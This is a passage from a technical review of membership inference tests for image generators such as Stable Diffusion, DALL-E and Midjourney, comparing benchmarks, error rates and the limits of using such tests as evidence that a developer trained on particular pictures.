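To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the random error in a variation is typically 0.10 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and non-members also have a bias of 0.05. A single variation would differ from the original image by about 0.10 for a member and 0.11 for a non-member, which is hard to tell apart. Averaging ten variations divides the random error by $\sqrt{10}$ but leaves the bias unchanged, so the distances become about 0.03 and 0.06.

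The argument is more convincing for small training sets than for large ones. It assumes that training minimises the error on each picture separately, but real training minimises the total error over all pictures. A model trained on a billion pictures may therefore keep a bias on any one of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that zero bias is a strong assumption, and in practice they expect only that members have a smaller bias than other pictures.

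The test did very well on models that the researchers trained themselves. On a small diffusion model trained on half of CIFAR-10, with the other half as non-members, the AUC was 96% and the test flagged 41% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. In that experiment, a neural network scored the difference between the original and the average. The network was trained on a labelled fifth of the data, which an outsider would not have. But a plain pixel distance was enough on a larger model trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, where the AUC was 97% and the test flagged 47% of members.

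The AUC was 81% on the public Stable Diffusion v1.4. The members came from LAION and the non-members from COCO, the same mismatch as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, so the score may partly reflect differences between the two collections.

Li and colleagues then tried OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a commercial service with a variation function. OpenAI had not disclosed the training set, so the researchers assumed it contained 30 famous paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Da Vinci, Dalí and Rembrandt. For non-members, they had Stable Diffusion 3 generate a picture from each painting's title. DALL-E 2 changed Monet's water lily pond very little but altered the number of flowers and lily pads in the generated counterpart. Across all the pictures, the AUC was 76% with one measure of pixel distance and 88% with another.

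This shows that the procedure can run on a closed service, but the members were paintings by masters and the non-members were AI-generated pictures, so the two groups differed in more than their presumed membership. The paintings are also among the most reproduced images on the web, so DALL-E 2 had probably trained on many copies of each. An illustrator whose drawing appeared on one website could not expect a similar result. The researchers note that some of the paintings may not have been in the training set and that the two groups may differ in other ways.

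The result also depends on how much noise the service adds. Accuracy held up across a range of moderate noise levels but declined at very high ones, where little of the submitted picture remains. Some services let the user choose the level, and others use a fixed default.

### Starting from the picture at increasing strengths

In *GenAI Confessions*, by Matyas Bohacek and Hany Farid, the auditor submits the suspect picture and a caption to an image-to-image function at increasing strengths. As the strength rises, the model fills in more of the picture itself, but its outputs should stay closer to the original if it trained on that picture.

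For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used strengths of 0.02, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, leaving out 0 because it returns the original picture. At each strength, they generated ten pictures and measured each one's distance from the original with DreamSim, which rates how different two pictures look to people from 0 (most similar) to 1 (most different). They kept only the smallest of the ten distances, so one close match was enough to produce a low score.

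Each suspect picture ends up with six distances, $d_1$ to $d_6$. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines them into a probability that the picture was a member:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_6 d_6)}}$$

The software sets the weights $w_0$ to $w_6$ using pictures whose membership is known. The procedure requires 60 generated pictures for each suspect picture, so testing a portfolio of 5,000 photographs would require generating 300,000 pictures.

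#### A model fine-tuned on 100 photographs

The main experiment used 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing similar things, that the researchers took with a smartphone around San Francisco Bay over two days in July 2024. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on one photograph from each pair for 100 training steps and kept the other as a non-member. ChatGPT wrote the captions.

The pairing is the best feature of this experiment because the same people took all the photographs with a phone over the same two days, so date, source and style are unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. A photographer who suspects a model was trained on their work could make a similar comparison, with unpublished pictures from the same shoot serving as non-members.

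The table shows the difference between members and non-members at each strength as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large. For the second row, the researchers had ChatGPT write a new caption that differed clearly from the one used in fine-tuning.

| Strength | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
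| Caption used in fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| New caption | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The test still worked with the new caption, though less well. This matters because an outsider rarely knows the caption a developer used.

The difference was as large at strength 1.0 as at 0.8. Since the starting picture hardly matters at 1.0, a test that used only the caption would probably have found the same difference. The starting picture adds most at intermediate strengths.

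To classify single pictures, Bohacek and Farid trained and tested the logistic regression on 400 sets of distances. Two hundred came from members, half with the original captions and half with the new ones. The other 200 came from non-members, which were the 100 held-back photographs and 100 pictures that DALL-E generated to match them. They trained on a random 80% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

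On average, 85% of the decisions were correct at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, so the test missed about 15% of members and wrongly flagged about 15% of non-members. At a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly flagged 74% of members. This second figure is less precise than it looks because each test round had only about 40 non-members. One mistake among 40 is already 2.5%, so a rate of 1% within a round effectively means no mistakes. Determining whether the test wrongly flags one picture in a hundred or one in a thousand would require many more non-members.

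Half of these non-members were pictures generated by DALL-E. A generator might respond differently to synthetic pictures than to photographs, whether or not it trained on them. In this experiment, the DALL-E pictures gave distances similar to those of the held-back photographs, so using them in place of photographs probably did little to distort the results.

#### Memorised pictures

The researchers also tested the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 74 pictures that Carlini and colleagues had extracted from it. The non-members were 74 pictures that DALL-E 2 generated from the same captions. With the classifier trained on the smartphone photographs, the test reached 93% accuracy and flagged 90% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier therefore also worked on a different version of Stable Diffusion and a different kind of picture.

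However, these were easy cases, because the model could reproduce all 74 pictures from their captions, which the auditor supplied. At high strength, the output was close to the memorised picture and far from the DALL-E picture, whichever of the two the researchers had submitted as the starting picture. The experiment confirms that the test detects memorised pictures, but an auditor could have detected them by entering the captions.

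When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on their own photographs for 1,000 steps instead of 100, the outputs also stayed close to the originals at almost every strength. They attribute this to memorisation, so at 1,000 steps the test was detecting copies of the training images rather than fainter traces of them.

#### Ten pictures on Midjourney

The only commercial service in the study was Midjourney v6, which the researchers operated by hand through Discord. They used 10 pictures that the service appeared to have memorised, following the New York Times's tests, and 10 generated counterparts from Stable Diffusion 3. They tested Midjourney's image weight, which ran from 0 to 3, at each whole number. A higher weight keeps the output closer to the submitted picture, the reverse of Stable Diffusion's scale.

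The outputs were again closer to the presumed members. But the classifier needed six distances measured at Stable Diffusion's strengths, so the researchers could not use it on Midjourney's four, and they report no accuracy for single pictures. The Midjourney result is a difference between two groups of 10, and the members were pictures the service had already been shown to reproduce. It does not show how often the test would correctly or wrongly flag an ordinary photograph on Midjourney.

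The method also needs an adjustable strength setting, which not every service offers. Bohacek and Farid think it might be possible to adapt the method to text-to-image generation, depending on why members stay closer to the original.

#### Why members stay closer

They offer two possible reasons. One is that training on a picture and its caption changes how the model removes noise from anything similar. When the auditor adds noise to that picture, the model would steer it back towards something close to the training version. More exposure to a picture and its caption would mean stronger steering, which would explain why memorised pictures changed least, followed by members with their original captions, members with new captions, and finally non-members.

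The other concerns the compressed space in which Stable Diffusion represents pictures. Training may leave that space uneven, with regions around training pictures that tend to draw in nearby starting points. An image-to-image run starts near the submitted picture and has a limited number of steps to move away, so if that picture was used in training, the run would often end up back at it. Li and colleagues describe a similar "region of attraction" around training pictures.

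Both explanations may be partly right, and neither team ran an experiment that separates them. Both also imply a risk of false positives. If the model pulls nearby pictures towards a training picture, it may do the same to a photograph it never trained on that shows the same building from the same spot. The output would then resemble that photograph too. The San Francisco pairs don't test this because they show similar scenes but are not near-duplicates.

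### How much depends on repetition

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) later re-ran several of these tests under common conditions in *Noise as a Probe* and added one of their own. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four collections, using between 416 and 2,500 pictures from each, and took the non-members from the same collections.

One test relies on a flaw in the way Stable Diffusion adds noise. Even at the last step, about 7% of the original picture's strength remains, so the model learns during training to make some use of it. The suspect model was fine-tuned from a public model, and the auditor runs the public model's generation process backwards on the picture being tested. This gives starting noise that contains a trace of the picture. The auditor then gives this noise and the picture's caption to the suspect model and measures how close the output is to the original.

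| Test | Average AUC, four collections | Average true positive rate at 1% false positives | AUC on COCO, training captions | AUC on COCO, machine-written captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 60% | 4% | 52% | 53% |
| Pang and Wang, classifier version | 70% | 11% | 73% | 53% |
| Lian and colleagues | 85% | 18% | 90% | 64% |

The test by Wu and colleagues fell from an accuracy of 98% or more in their own experiments to little better than guessing on COCO, which supports the suspicion that it had been detecting which collection a picture came from. The test by Pang and Wang also did worse than in their own paper, probably in part because these fine-tuning sets had more than 100 pictures. It was close to chance on COCO and on a collection of Flickr photographs when the training captions were unavailable. The test by Lian and colleagues is the strongest of the three, but the auditor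 must supply the starting noise, which is possible with software for running open models but not through a website that takes only a prompt.

An auditor who can query the noise predictor directly does considerably better. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, compare the model's noise prediction under the picture's own caption with its prediction under other captions, such as an empty one or one from a random picture. If *r* is the error of the prediction under the original caption and $\delta$ is the change in the prediction when the caption changes, the score is

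$$v = \frac{\langle r, \delta \rangle}{\|\delta\|}$$

where $\langle r, \delta \rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding values. A negative score means that moving the prediction a little towards the one for the other caption would reduce the error. For a member, training has already fitted the prediction to the original caption, so there is less room for improvement and the score tends to be higher. The test averages the scores over many captions, noise levels and random draws.

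Cha and colleagues used this test to track how detectable membership became as they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 10,000 Flickr photographs, in batches of 16. After 20,000 steps, or 32 passes through the photographs, the AUC was 92%, and the test flagged 35% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. After 64 passes, these figures were 99% and 88%. The most obvious test, which compares only the size of the noise-prediction error, remained weak throughout, so a test can fail even when the model contains plenty of evidence of membership.

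Even 32 passes are many more than a picture usually gets in pre-training, which Liang and You (2024) put at one or two. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, they found that several earlier experiments had trained small models on each picture at least 300 times. They call this over-training and consider it one of two basic flaws in earlier evaluations of membership tests. The other is taking members and non-members from different sources.

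The high scores apply best to cases that resemble the experiments, such as a hobbyist's model fine-tuned for hundreds of passes on one illustrator's drawings. On Stable Diffusion's pre-training data, using non-members chosen to resemble the training images, Qi and colleagues measured an AUC of about 50% for the variation test by Li and colleagues and about 60% for the caption test by Pang and Wang. The test by Cha and colleagues also reached only 60% on this data, even with access to the noise predictor.

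## Membership tests on large and commercial models

To evaluate a membership test on pre-training data, researchers need images that the developer did not train on but that otherwise resemble the training images. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION, a public collection, and held nothing out, so researchers had to find their own non-members. They usually use COCO, whose everyday scenes with plain captions look quite different from LAION's mix of shop photographs, posters, logos and art.

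### Matching the two groups

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues built a better-matched benchmark, LAION-mi, in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*. The members come from the roughly 600 million LAION images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained on. The non-members come from a sister collection whose captions LAION machine-translated into English from other languages. The model's developers trained only on images whose captions were originally in English.

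Some pictures appear on both English and foreign-language pages, so a supposed non-member could be a member with a different caption. For each of 160,000 candidates, the researchers retrieved up to 40 similar images from LAION and dropped the candidate if its nearest English-captioned match was too close by CLIP's measure. This removed about 75% of the candidates. They looked through 300 of the rest and found no duplicates, which suggests that fewer than 1% of the remaining non-members had one.

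The translated captions caused a bigger problem, because a simple classifier could tell members from non-members by their captions with 90% accuracy. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate the two groups and kept only the members it mistook for non-members. They did this three times, with a new classifier each time, and kept 40,000 of about 5 million members. By the end, a classifier did little better than guessing, whether it used the captions or the pictures.

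The remaining members have captions that resemble machine translations, so they are not typical of Stable Diffusion's training data. LAION-mi is therefore better for checking whether a test can detect membership at all than for estimating how often it would detect an ordinary training image.

On LAION-mi, the best of the tests that used the model's parameters flagged 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. After the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 633 Pokémon pictures, one of these tests flagged 99.5% of members. A black-box test that generated a picture from the caption and compared pixels flagged 0.35% of LAION-mi members, fewer than random guessing would. The researchers found that some random samples of the benchmark gave results almost ten times better than others, so they averaged over 100 samples.

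### The blind baseline

CopyMark, a 2024 benchmark by Liang and You, includes both older comparisons and better-matched ones. The table gives the AUC of three tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with non-members taken first from COCO and then from LAION's translated collection.

| Test | What it measures | AUC, COCO non-members | AUC, LAION non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | mismatch after adding a little noise and removing it | 70% | 52% |
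| PIA | difference between noise predictions for the clean and the noisy picture | 76% | 54% |
| PFAMI | error on the picture compared with error on cropped versions | 59% | 51% |

All three are loss-based tests, which use the model's noise-prediction error (the loss). They require internal access, which provides more information than any customer of a commercial service has. They also scored between 50% and 52% on two other models that had trained on each picture about once.

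Most of the apparent success with COCO therefore came from distribution shift, a systematic difference between the two groups of pictures that is unrelated to membership. Liang and You showed this more directly with a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the pictures without querying the generator. They trained an ordinary image-recognition network on labelled members and non-members, then tested it on new pictures. In an older benchmark that took members from one collection of faces and non-members from another, the network flagged 99% of members and 1% of non-members, while the best loss-based test flagged 50% and 2%. In the COCO comparison, the blind baseline flagged 90% of members and 12% of non-members.

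When a classifier that ignores the model does this well, a high score on the same benchmark is not evidence that a test detects training. When the non-members came from LAION, the blind baseline flagged 46% of members and 39% of non-members, so membership was much harder to infer from the pictures alone.

Liang and You also checked whether a threshold's error rates stayed the same on new data, by choosing the threshold on one set of 5,000 pictures and applying it to another. Researchers had commonly chosen a threshold and reported its error rates on the same pictures. The loss-based tests kept roughly the same false positive rate on the new set, but they found hardly any members.

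Another test, GSA, trains a classifier on gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change if it trained on the picture. It perfectly separated members from non-members in the first set. On the second set of LAION pictures, a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of non-members flagged 27% of non-members and 70% of members.

That is far too many false positives to support an accusation, but it is better than the blind baseline, so the parameters may contain some trace of membership that the loss-based tests miss. The classifier may instead have picked up leftover differences between the captions, which a network given only the pictures could not detect. Either way, an auditor would need the parameters and thousands of pictures whose membership was already known.

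### Rewording the caption

Qi and colleagues presented SD-MIA, a test for pre-training data, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The test needs only prompts and finished pictures. It relies on the idea that training ties a picture so closely to its caption that slightly different captions still produce much the same output. Rewording a caption the model never trained on should change the output more.

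They first checked this idea with internal access to Stable Diffusion by slightly changing the numerical version of the caption. The model reproduced members about as well as before, but it reproduced non-members much worse.

In the black-box version, the auditor starts from the picture's caption, or has a captioning program write one. A language model, GPT-5 in the experiments, then rewrites the caption at three levels:

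- Wording: "a cat on a chair" might become "a cat sitting on a chair".
- Style: the subject stays the same, but the new caption asks for an oil painting or a cartoon.
- Content: the style stays the same, but the cat on a chair might become a dog on a sofa.

The software discards rewritten captions whose similarity to the original is below 0.9 for changes of wording, 0.8 for changes of style or 0.6 for changes of content.

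The auditor generates ten pictures from each rewritten caption, and a captioning program describes the suspect picture and every output. CLIP converts the pictures and descriptions into numbers. The resemblance between the suspect picture $x$ and an output $\hat{x}$ is

$$s = h_v(x)\cdot h_v(\hat{x}) + h_t(d_x)\cdot h_t(d_{\hat{x}})$$

where $h_v$ gives the numbers for a picture, $h_t$ gives the numbers for a text, and $d_x$ and $d_{\hat{x}}$ are the two descriptions. The first term compares how the pictures look, and the second compares what the captioning program saw in them.

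At each level, the auditor averages only the highest scores. The model may closely reproduce even a member image in only one or two of ten attempts, and averaging all ten would obscure those matches. A non-member should rarely produce any close matches.

Finally, the auditor combines the three levels and subtracts the score the original caption gets under the same procedure. A result near zero means rewording made little difference, which suggests membership. The subtraction also helps with pictures that are easy to draw from any description, since they score highly under the original caption too.

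Even with one rewritten caption per level, the procedure needs 40 generated pictures for each suspect picture, including ten for the original caption.

The table compares SD-MIA with the caption test by Pang and Wang, which was the strongest earlier black-box test in this experiment.

| Model | SD-MIA, AUC | SD-MIA, true positive rate at 5% false positives | Pang and Wang, AUC | Pang and Wang, true positive rate at 5% false positives |
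|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.2 | 66% | 17% | 60% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 66% | 16% | 61% | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 66% | 14% | 60% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion v3.5 | 67% | 18% | 47% | 1% |

The first three rows use LAION-mi. The last uses a newer benchmark, FlickrMIA-25, in which membership is an assumption.

SD-MIA's improvement in AUC is real, and notable for a test without internal access, but its improvement in the true positive rate is less certain. On version 1.4, the two tests' true positive rates differ by 1.4 percentage points, while each varied by about 4 points between repeated runs.

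SD-MIA also beat Pang and Wang's test on Infinity, a generator that produces pictures token by token, but with an AUC of only 59%. Jeon, Kim and colleagues argue that earlier membership tests become ineffective when the training caption is unknown and a machine-written one replaces it. Qi and colleagues found that this substitution only slightly reduced SD-MIA's performance, perhaps because the method changes the caption anyway.

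### When members are rare

Suppose an auditor applies SD-MIA to 6,600 pictures, of which 600 were in the training data. At the best rates in the table, the test correctly flags 18.33% of the members (110 pictures) and wrongly flags 5% of the non-members (300). Only 27% of the 410 flagged pictures are members.

In general, with *m* members and *n* non-members, the share of flagged pictures that are members is

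$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot m}{\text{TPR}\cdot m + \text{FPR}\cdot n}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The same test gives very different results depending on the mix.

| Non-members for each member | Share of flagged pictures that are members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 4% |

With ten non-members for each member, a flag still raises the chance that a picture is a member from 9% to 27%. Raising it to 95% would require a true positive rate 190 times the false positive rate, and SD-MIA's best ratio is under 4. A stricter threshold usually improves the ratio but finds fewer members. On Infinity, the test flagged 6.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, so with the same mix, 38% of flagged pictures would be members.

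Qi and colleagues also ran their experiments with ten non-members for each member, and SD-MIA's AUC on version 1.4 stayed at 66%. They describe this as robustness, but AUC compares one member with one non-member at a time, so the ratio should not affect it except by chance. An unchanged AUC also does not mean fewer false accusations.

### Pooling pictures

When Qi and colleagues pooled the evidence from sets of 30 pictures, the AUC rose above 95%, which is about what simple statistics predicts. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 66% means that the averages of the two groups are about 0.58 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 30 pictures divides the random variation by $\sqrt{30}$, about 5.5, but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. The gap is therefore 3.2 of the new, smaller standard deviations, which gives an AUC of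 about 99%.

This assumes that the developer used every picture in one set and none in the other. If the developer used only a third of a photographer's pictures, the average gap would shrink to a third of its size. The same 30 pictures would then give an AUC of about 77%, and the photographer would need roughly nine times as many to reach the original AUC.

Pooling also amplifies distribution shift, so larger sets make the result look more conclusive whether or not membership is the cause. Suppose a test detects nothing about training, but the suspect pictures score 0.2 standard deviations higher for some other reason, such as having more specific captions. The AUC would be 56% for single pictures, 78% for sets of 30, and 99% for sets of 300.

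LAION-mi may have a small shift of this kind. To check their benchmarks, Qi and colleagues trained a classifier on the CLIP numbers alone, and it separated LAION-mi's members from its non-members with 53.3% accuracy. They consider this nearly equivalent to guessing, which is fair for single pictures. But if the extra 3.3 points reflect a real difference, the same classifier would reach an AUC of about 74% on sets of 30 without querying the generator. The shift would not explain an AUC above 95%, but 74% would be a much tougher baseline than 50%. Claims about sets therefore need a blind baseline that is also tested on sets.

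### A set-level test with internal access

*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a membership test that reaches a formal statistical decision about a set of images. The test is meant for legal proceedings, where a trusted arbitrator would run it. The owner gives the arbitrator a set of published images that the developer may have used and a set of unpublished images from the same body of work.

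The arbitrator runs both sets through the model and records several measurements for each picture. Some come from earlier membership tests, such as SecMI and PIA, and one is the noise-prediction error at ten noise levels. With full access, the arbitrator can add two more. For the more useful one, the arbitrator replaces with noise the fifth of the compressed picture that most affects the error, then measures how well the model restores it.

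A logistic regression learns from four fifths of the pictures to tell published from unpublished and then scores the remaining fifth. The arbitrator repeats this until every picture has a score from a model that did not train on it. Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, then gives

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_P - \bar{s}_U}{\sqrt{v_P/n_P + v_U/n_U}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score, *v* is the variance of the scores and *n* is the number of pictures, for the published set *P* and the unpublished set *U*. The denominator shrinks as the sets grow, so a small gap can become convincing. The arbitrator concludes that the developer used the set only if a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

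Averaging scores across a set of pictures detected training data much better than relying on the highest-scoring picture. With sets of 1,000 pictures and a false positive rate of 1%, the highest-score rule detected between 0% and 33% of the sets used in training, depending on the model, while CDI, which averages, detected between 25% and 100%. One unusual non-member can raise a set's highest score but barely changes the average of 1,000 scores.

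The number of pictures the owner needs varies widely. An extended version, *CDI* (2024), gives enough training details to calculate how many times each model trained on each picture.

| Model and training data | Approximate passes over each picture | Pictures needed with full access | Pictures needed with noise predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-ViT, deeper version, 83,000 COCO pictures | 3,100 | 70 | 70 |
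| DiT at 512 pixels, 1.2 million ImageNet pictures | 85 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| U-ViT at 512 pixels, 1.2 million ImageNet pictures | 430 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Latent diffusion model, 1.2 million ImageNet pictures | 180 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

CDI's figure of 70 pictures comes from a small model that had trained on each picture thousands of times. Even the ImageNet models had trained on each picture at least 85 times, compared with once or twice for Stable Diffusion. An owner would probably need many more pictures to test a model pre-trained on a billion images, but CDI's experiments do not show how many.

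On some models, CDI still gave a positive result when the developer had trained on only a fifth of the suspect set, provided the set was large. The unpublished set can be smaller than the published one, though this can increase the number of published pictures needed. With one unpublished picture for every ten published, that number rose from 200 to 800 for one of the COCO models.

To check for false positives, the researchers filled both sets with non-members. CDI found no significant difference between them, even with 10,000 pictures in the suspect set. But both sets came from the same research collection, so there was no distribution shift that could cause a false positive. A real owner may not have such well-matched pictures.

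The researchers suggest comparing a creator's published work with their unpublished work or with sketches for the published pieces. But photographers tend to publish their best shots, and a sketch has more blank paper than a finished painting. Noise-prediction error depends on how detailed a picture is as well as on whether the model was trained on it, so a classifier trained to separate the two sets could rely on the difference in detail. If it did, a large enough set would produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

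The other obstacle is access to the model. CDI needs at least the model's noise prediction for a chosen picture at a chosen noise level, so an arbitrator could use it on a closed model only if the company cooperated or was ordered to. In an article for CISPA, the research centre where several of CDI's developers work, Koltermann (2025) describes the method as largely a theoretical proof of concept. Kowalczuk told him that the pictures must also meet very stringent criteria.

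### DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o

SD-MIA needs no such access, so Qi and colleagues also tried it on three closed models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0. They report that it performed well on all three and beat the earlier black-box test each time. They conclude that membership tests on pre-training data can be reliable for closed services.

That conclusion depends on FlickrMIA-25, the benchmark the researchers built for models whose training data is unknown. Its members are pictures from LAION, which the researchers assume the companies used for training. This is plausible because LAION is a list of links to pictures on the open web, and a company's own crawler could have found many of the same ones. But neither company has confirmed it. If a company used only some of these pictures, the experiment would probably understate how well SD-MIA works. If it used none,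 any success would come entirely from differences between the pictures labeled members and those labeled non-members.

The non-members are photographs that appeared on Flickr after 1 January 2025. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, so it could not have trained on the Flickr copies, though someone could have posted the same photographs elsewhere earlier. The cutoff date is a weaker guarantee of non-membership for GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI released in 2025.

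Choosing non-members by date and website also introduces the kind of distribution shift that inflated earlier results. LAION contains many logos, advertisements and product photographs, while Flickr consists mostly of photographs that people chose to share. A generator might draw a well-known logo much the same way however the prompt is worded, even if it never trained on that particular file.

Qi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They filtered the pictures so that the CLIP numbers of the two groups had similar distributions, and a plot shows the groups overlapping. A classifier trained on those numbers reached 51.8% accuracy, again close to guessing. This is a better control than most earlier studies had, and it matters here because SD-MIA compares pictures using the same version of CLIP.

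Similar pictures may not be enough to make a membership test fair, because the captions of training and non-training images can still differ. In LAION-mi, before filtering, the pictures in the two groups were already fairly similar, but a classifier could separate the captions with 90% accuracy. Caption differences could also affect SD-MIA, which works by rewording captions, but Qi and colleagues give no separate accuracy figure for the captions in FlickrMIA-25.

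They also tested Stable Diffusion v3.5 on FlickrMIA-25, and the results are the other reason for caution. SecMI had an AUC of 35%, and a plain comparison of noise-prediction errors had 42%. If the groups were alike and a test found no trace of training, its AUC should be close to 50%. At 35%, SecMI tended to rate the Flickr photographs as more likely members than the LAION pictures. The groups must therefore differ in some way that the classifier missed and that affects the model's behaviour. One possibility is fine texture, which has a large effect on noise prediction and a much smaller effect on CLIP.

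This means that the classifier's near-chance accuracy cannot rule out a shift, but it does not show that a shift produced SD-MIA's results. SD-MIA's AUC on FlickrMIA-25 was almost the same as on LAION-mi, where membership is known, which counts in its favour. A network trained on the full pictures and captions, like Liang and You's blind baseline but with text included, would be a stricter check.

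A service that rewrites prompts may also interfere with the test. SD-MIA depends on controlled changes of wording, and the rewriting could add other changes or undo the auditor's. That would usually weaken the signal, but it might make some kinds of caption look more stable than others.

No independent team seems to have repeated the closed-model experiment. The other published experiments on commercial services are smaller. Li and colleagues tested DALL-E 2, and *GenAI Confessions* tested Midjourney v6. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image models, and none of these experiments applies directly to them.

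## Why a positive result may not prove use

Better benchmarks alone would not settle whether a closed service trained on a particular picture. A high score on a membership test is evidence of training only if the model would rarely have produced that score without training on the picture, and an outsider cannot see how the model would have behaved otherwise. A model trained on a very large collection may also produce almost the same outputs with or without any one picture, leaving little for a test to detect.

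### The comparison an outsider cannot make

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, ask what it would take to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer used someone's data. They treat this as a hypothesis test. Imagine that a developer has collected a training set $D$ that includes the picture $x$, and then tosses a fair coin. On heads, the developer trains on all of $D$. On tails, the developer removes $x$ first. The hypotheses are:

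- $H_0$: the developer trained the model without $x$.
- $H_1$: the developer trained the model with $x$.

The auditor calculates a score $T(f,x)$ from the model $f$ and the picture, and accuses the developer if the score falls in some range $S$. The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right]$$

The probability covers all the models that training without $x$ might have produced, because training is partly random, for example in the order of the pictures. To estimate it, an auditor would train many models on $D$ without $x$ and count how often the test wrongly indicated that $x$ was used. Researchers can do this with small models. For a commercial generator, the auditor knows neither $D$ nor the exact training procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can put a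 limit on the false positive rate of a membership test on such a model.

Published error rates usually come from running the test on one model with many known non-members and counting the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this rate differs widely from the chance of wrongly flagging a particular picture $x$. Suppose a model that never trained on $x$ still has a 50% chance of predicting it very well, but always predicts other non-members badly. A test that flags well-predicted pictures will have a measured false positive rate of 0% on the other non-members, but its true rate for $x$ is 50%. The picture $x$ might be a photograph of a landmark from the usual viewpoint, which the model can learn from other people's photographs.

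Error rates from other cases can be useful if the cases are similar enough. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that DNA analysts calculate the chance of a coincidental match for the relevant population, because gene frequencies differ between ethnic groups. An auditor could similarly estimate how often a membership test gives false positives, using pictures that closely resemble the suspect picture but were not in the training data. Much of the dispute is about whether an auditor can find such pictures.

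### Newer pictures, matched pictures and withheld drafts

The easiest non-members to find are pictures made after the developer trained the model. Qi and colleagues used such pictures in FlickrMIA-25, which left their results open to distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a much better test could not give convincing evidence with such pictures, because its error rate would still be measured on the wrong ones. The approach remains normal practice. *DIME* (2026), a recent membership test for diffusion models, uses the same two hypotheses and notes that earlier work recommends setting the threshold on held-out data. That threshold is reliable only for pictures that resemble the held-out ones.

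An auditor can reduce the difference by choosing non-members that closely match the suspect data. Researchers compared scientific papers from the month before a language model's cutoff date, the latest date of its training data, with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that this deals with the shift but see three other problems. The method works only for material published shortly before the cutoff, so it would not help a photographer whose pictures went online in 2015. Cutoff dates are also unreliable, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include later material. Finally, the test may be very weak, because a cutoff in April means only that the developer collected its latest data in April. If its crawler last visited a photo-sharing site the previous summer, none of the site's spring pictures are in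 the training data, even if the developer used all the older ones.

A third approach compares published work with drafts that the creator withheld. *CDI* relies on a version of this. Finished work often differs from drafts, but Zhang and colleagues think a more serious problem is that publishing a work changes the rest of the web.

They illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. This is the ideal case for the method, because only chance separates the published version from the alternative. Now suppose a developer removes every passage of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. A language model trained on the remaining data will still assign a higher probability to the text about Harry Potter than to the same text about Leo Osborne,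 so the test will wrongly indicate that the developer used the books. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

A generator can learn to draw a film character without training on the film. Suppose a studio has two equally good designs for a robot, picks one by coin toss, and releases a film with it. A developer excludes every frame of the film from its training data but includes fans' drawings and photographs of costumes and toys. The generator then draws the released robot well and the other one badly, which the studio could wrongly take as proof that the developer used the film. A real example of the problem is CommonCanvas-XL-C, which drew Spider-Man after training only on Creative Commons photographs.

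The objection is much weaker for obscure work. If nobody copied, discussed or imitated an illustrator's drawings, publishing them changed little else on the web. An illustrator who had chosen at random which drawings to publish could reasonably compare them with the unpublished ones, although few people do this before they need the evidence.

### A model with a known twin

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how much an auditor could learn from having the missing model, a twin trained without the documents in question. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the data and the training procedure. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a training stage of 50 billion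 tokens with the chosen documents added. The institute's own run of that stage served as the twin, since it had processed the same data in the same order without those documents.

Even with this ideal comparison, single documents were hard to identify. For unseen documents inserted once, comparing the two models' predictions gave an AUC of 77% and flagged only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Tests that used only the target model stayed within seven percentage points of chance.

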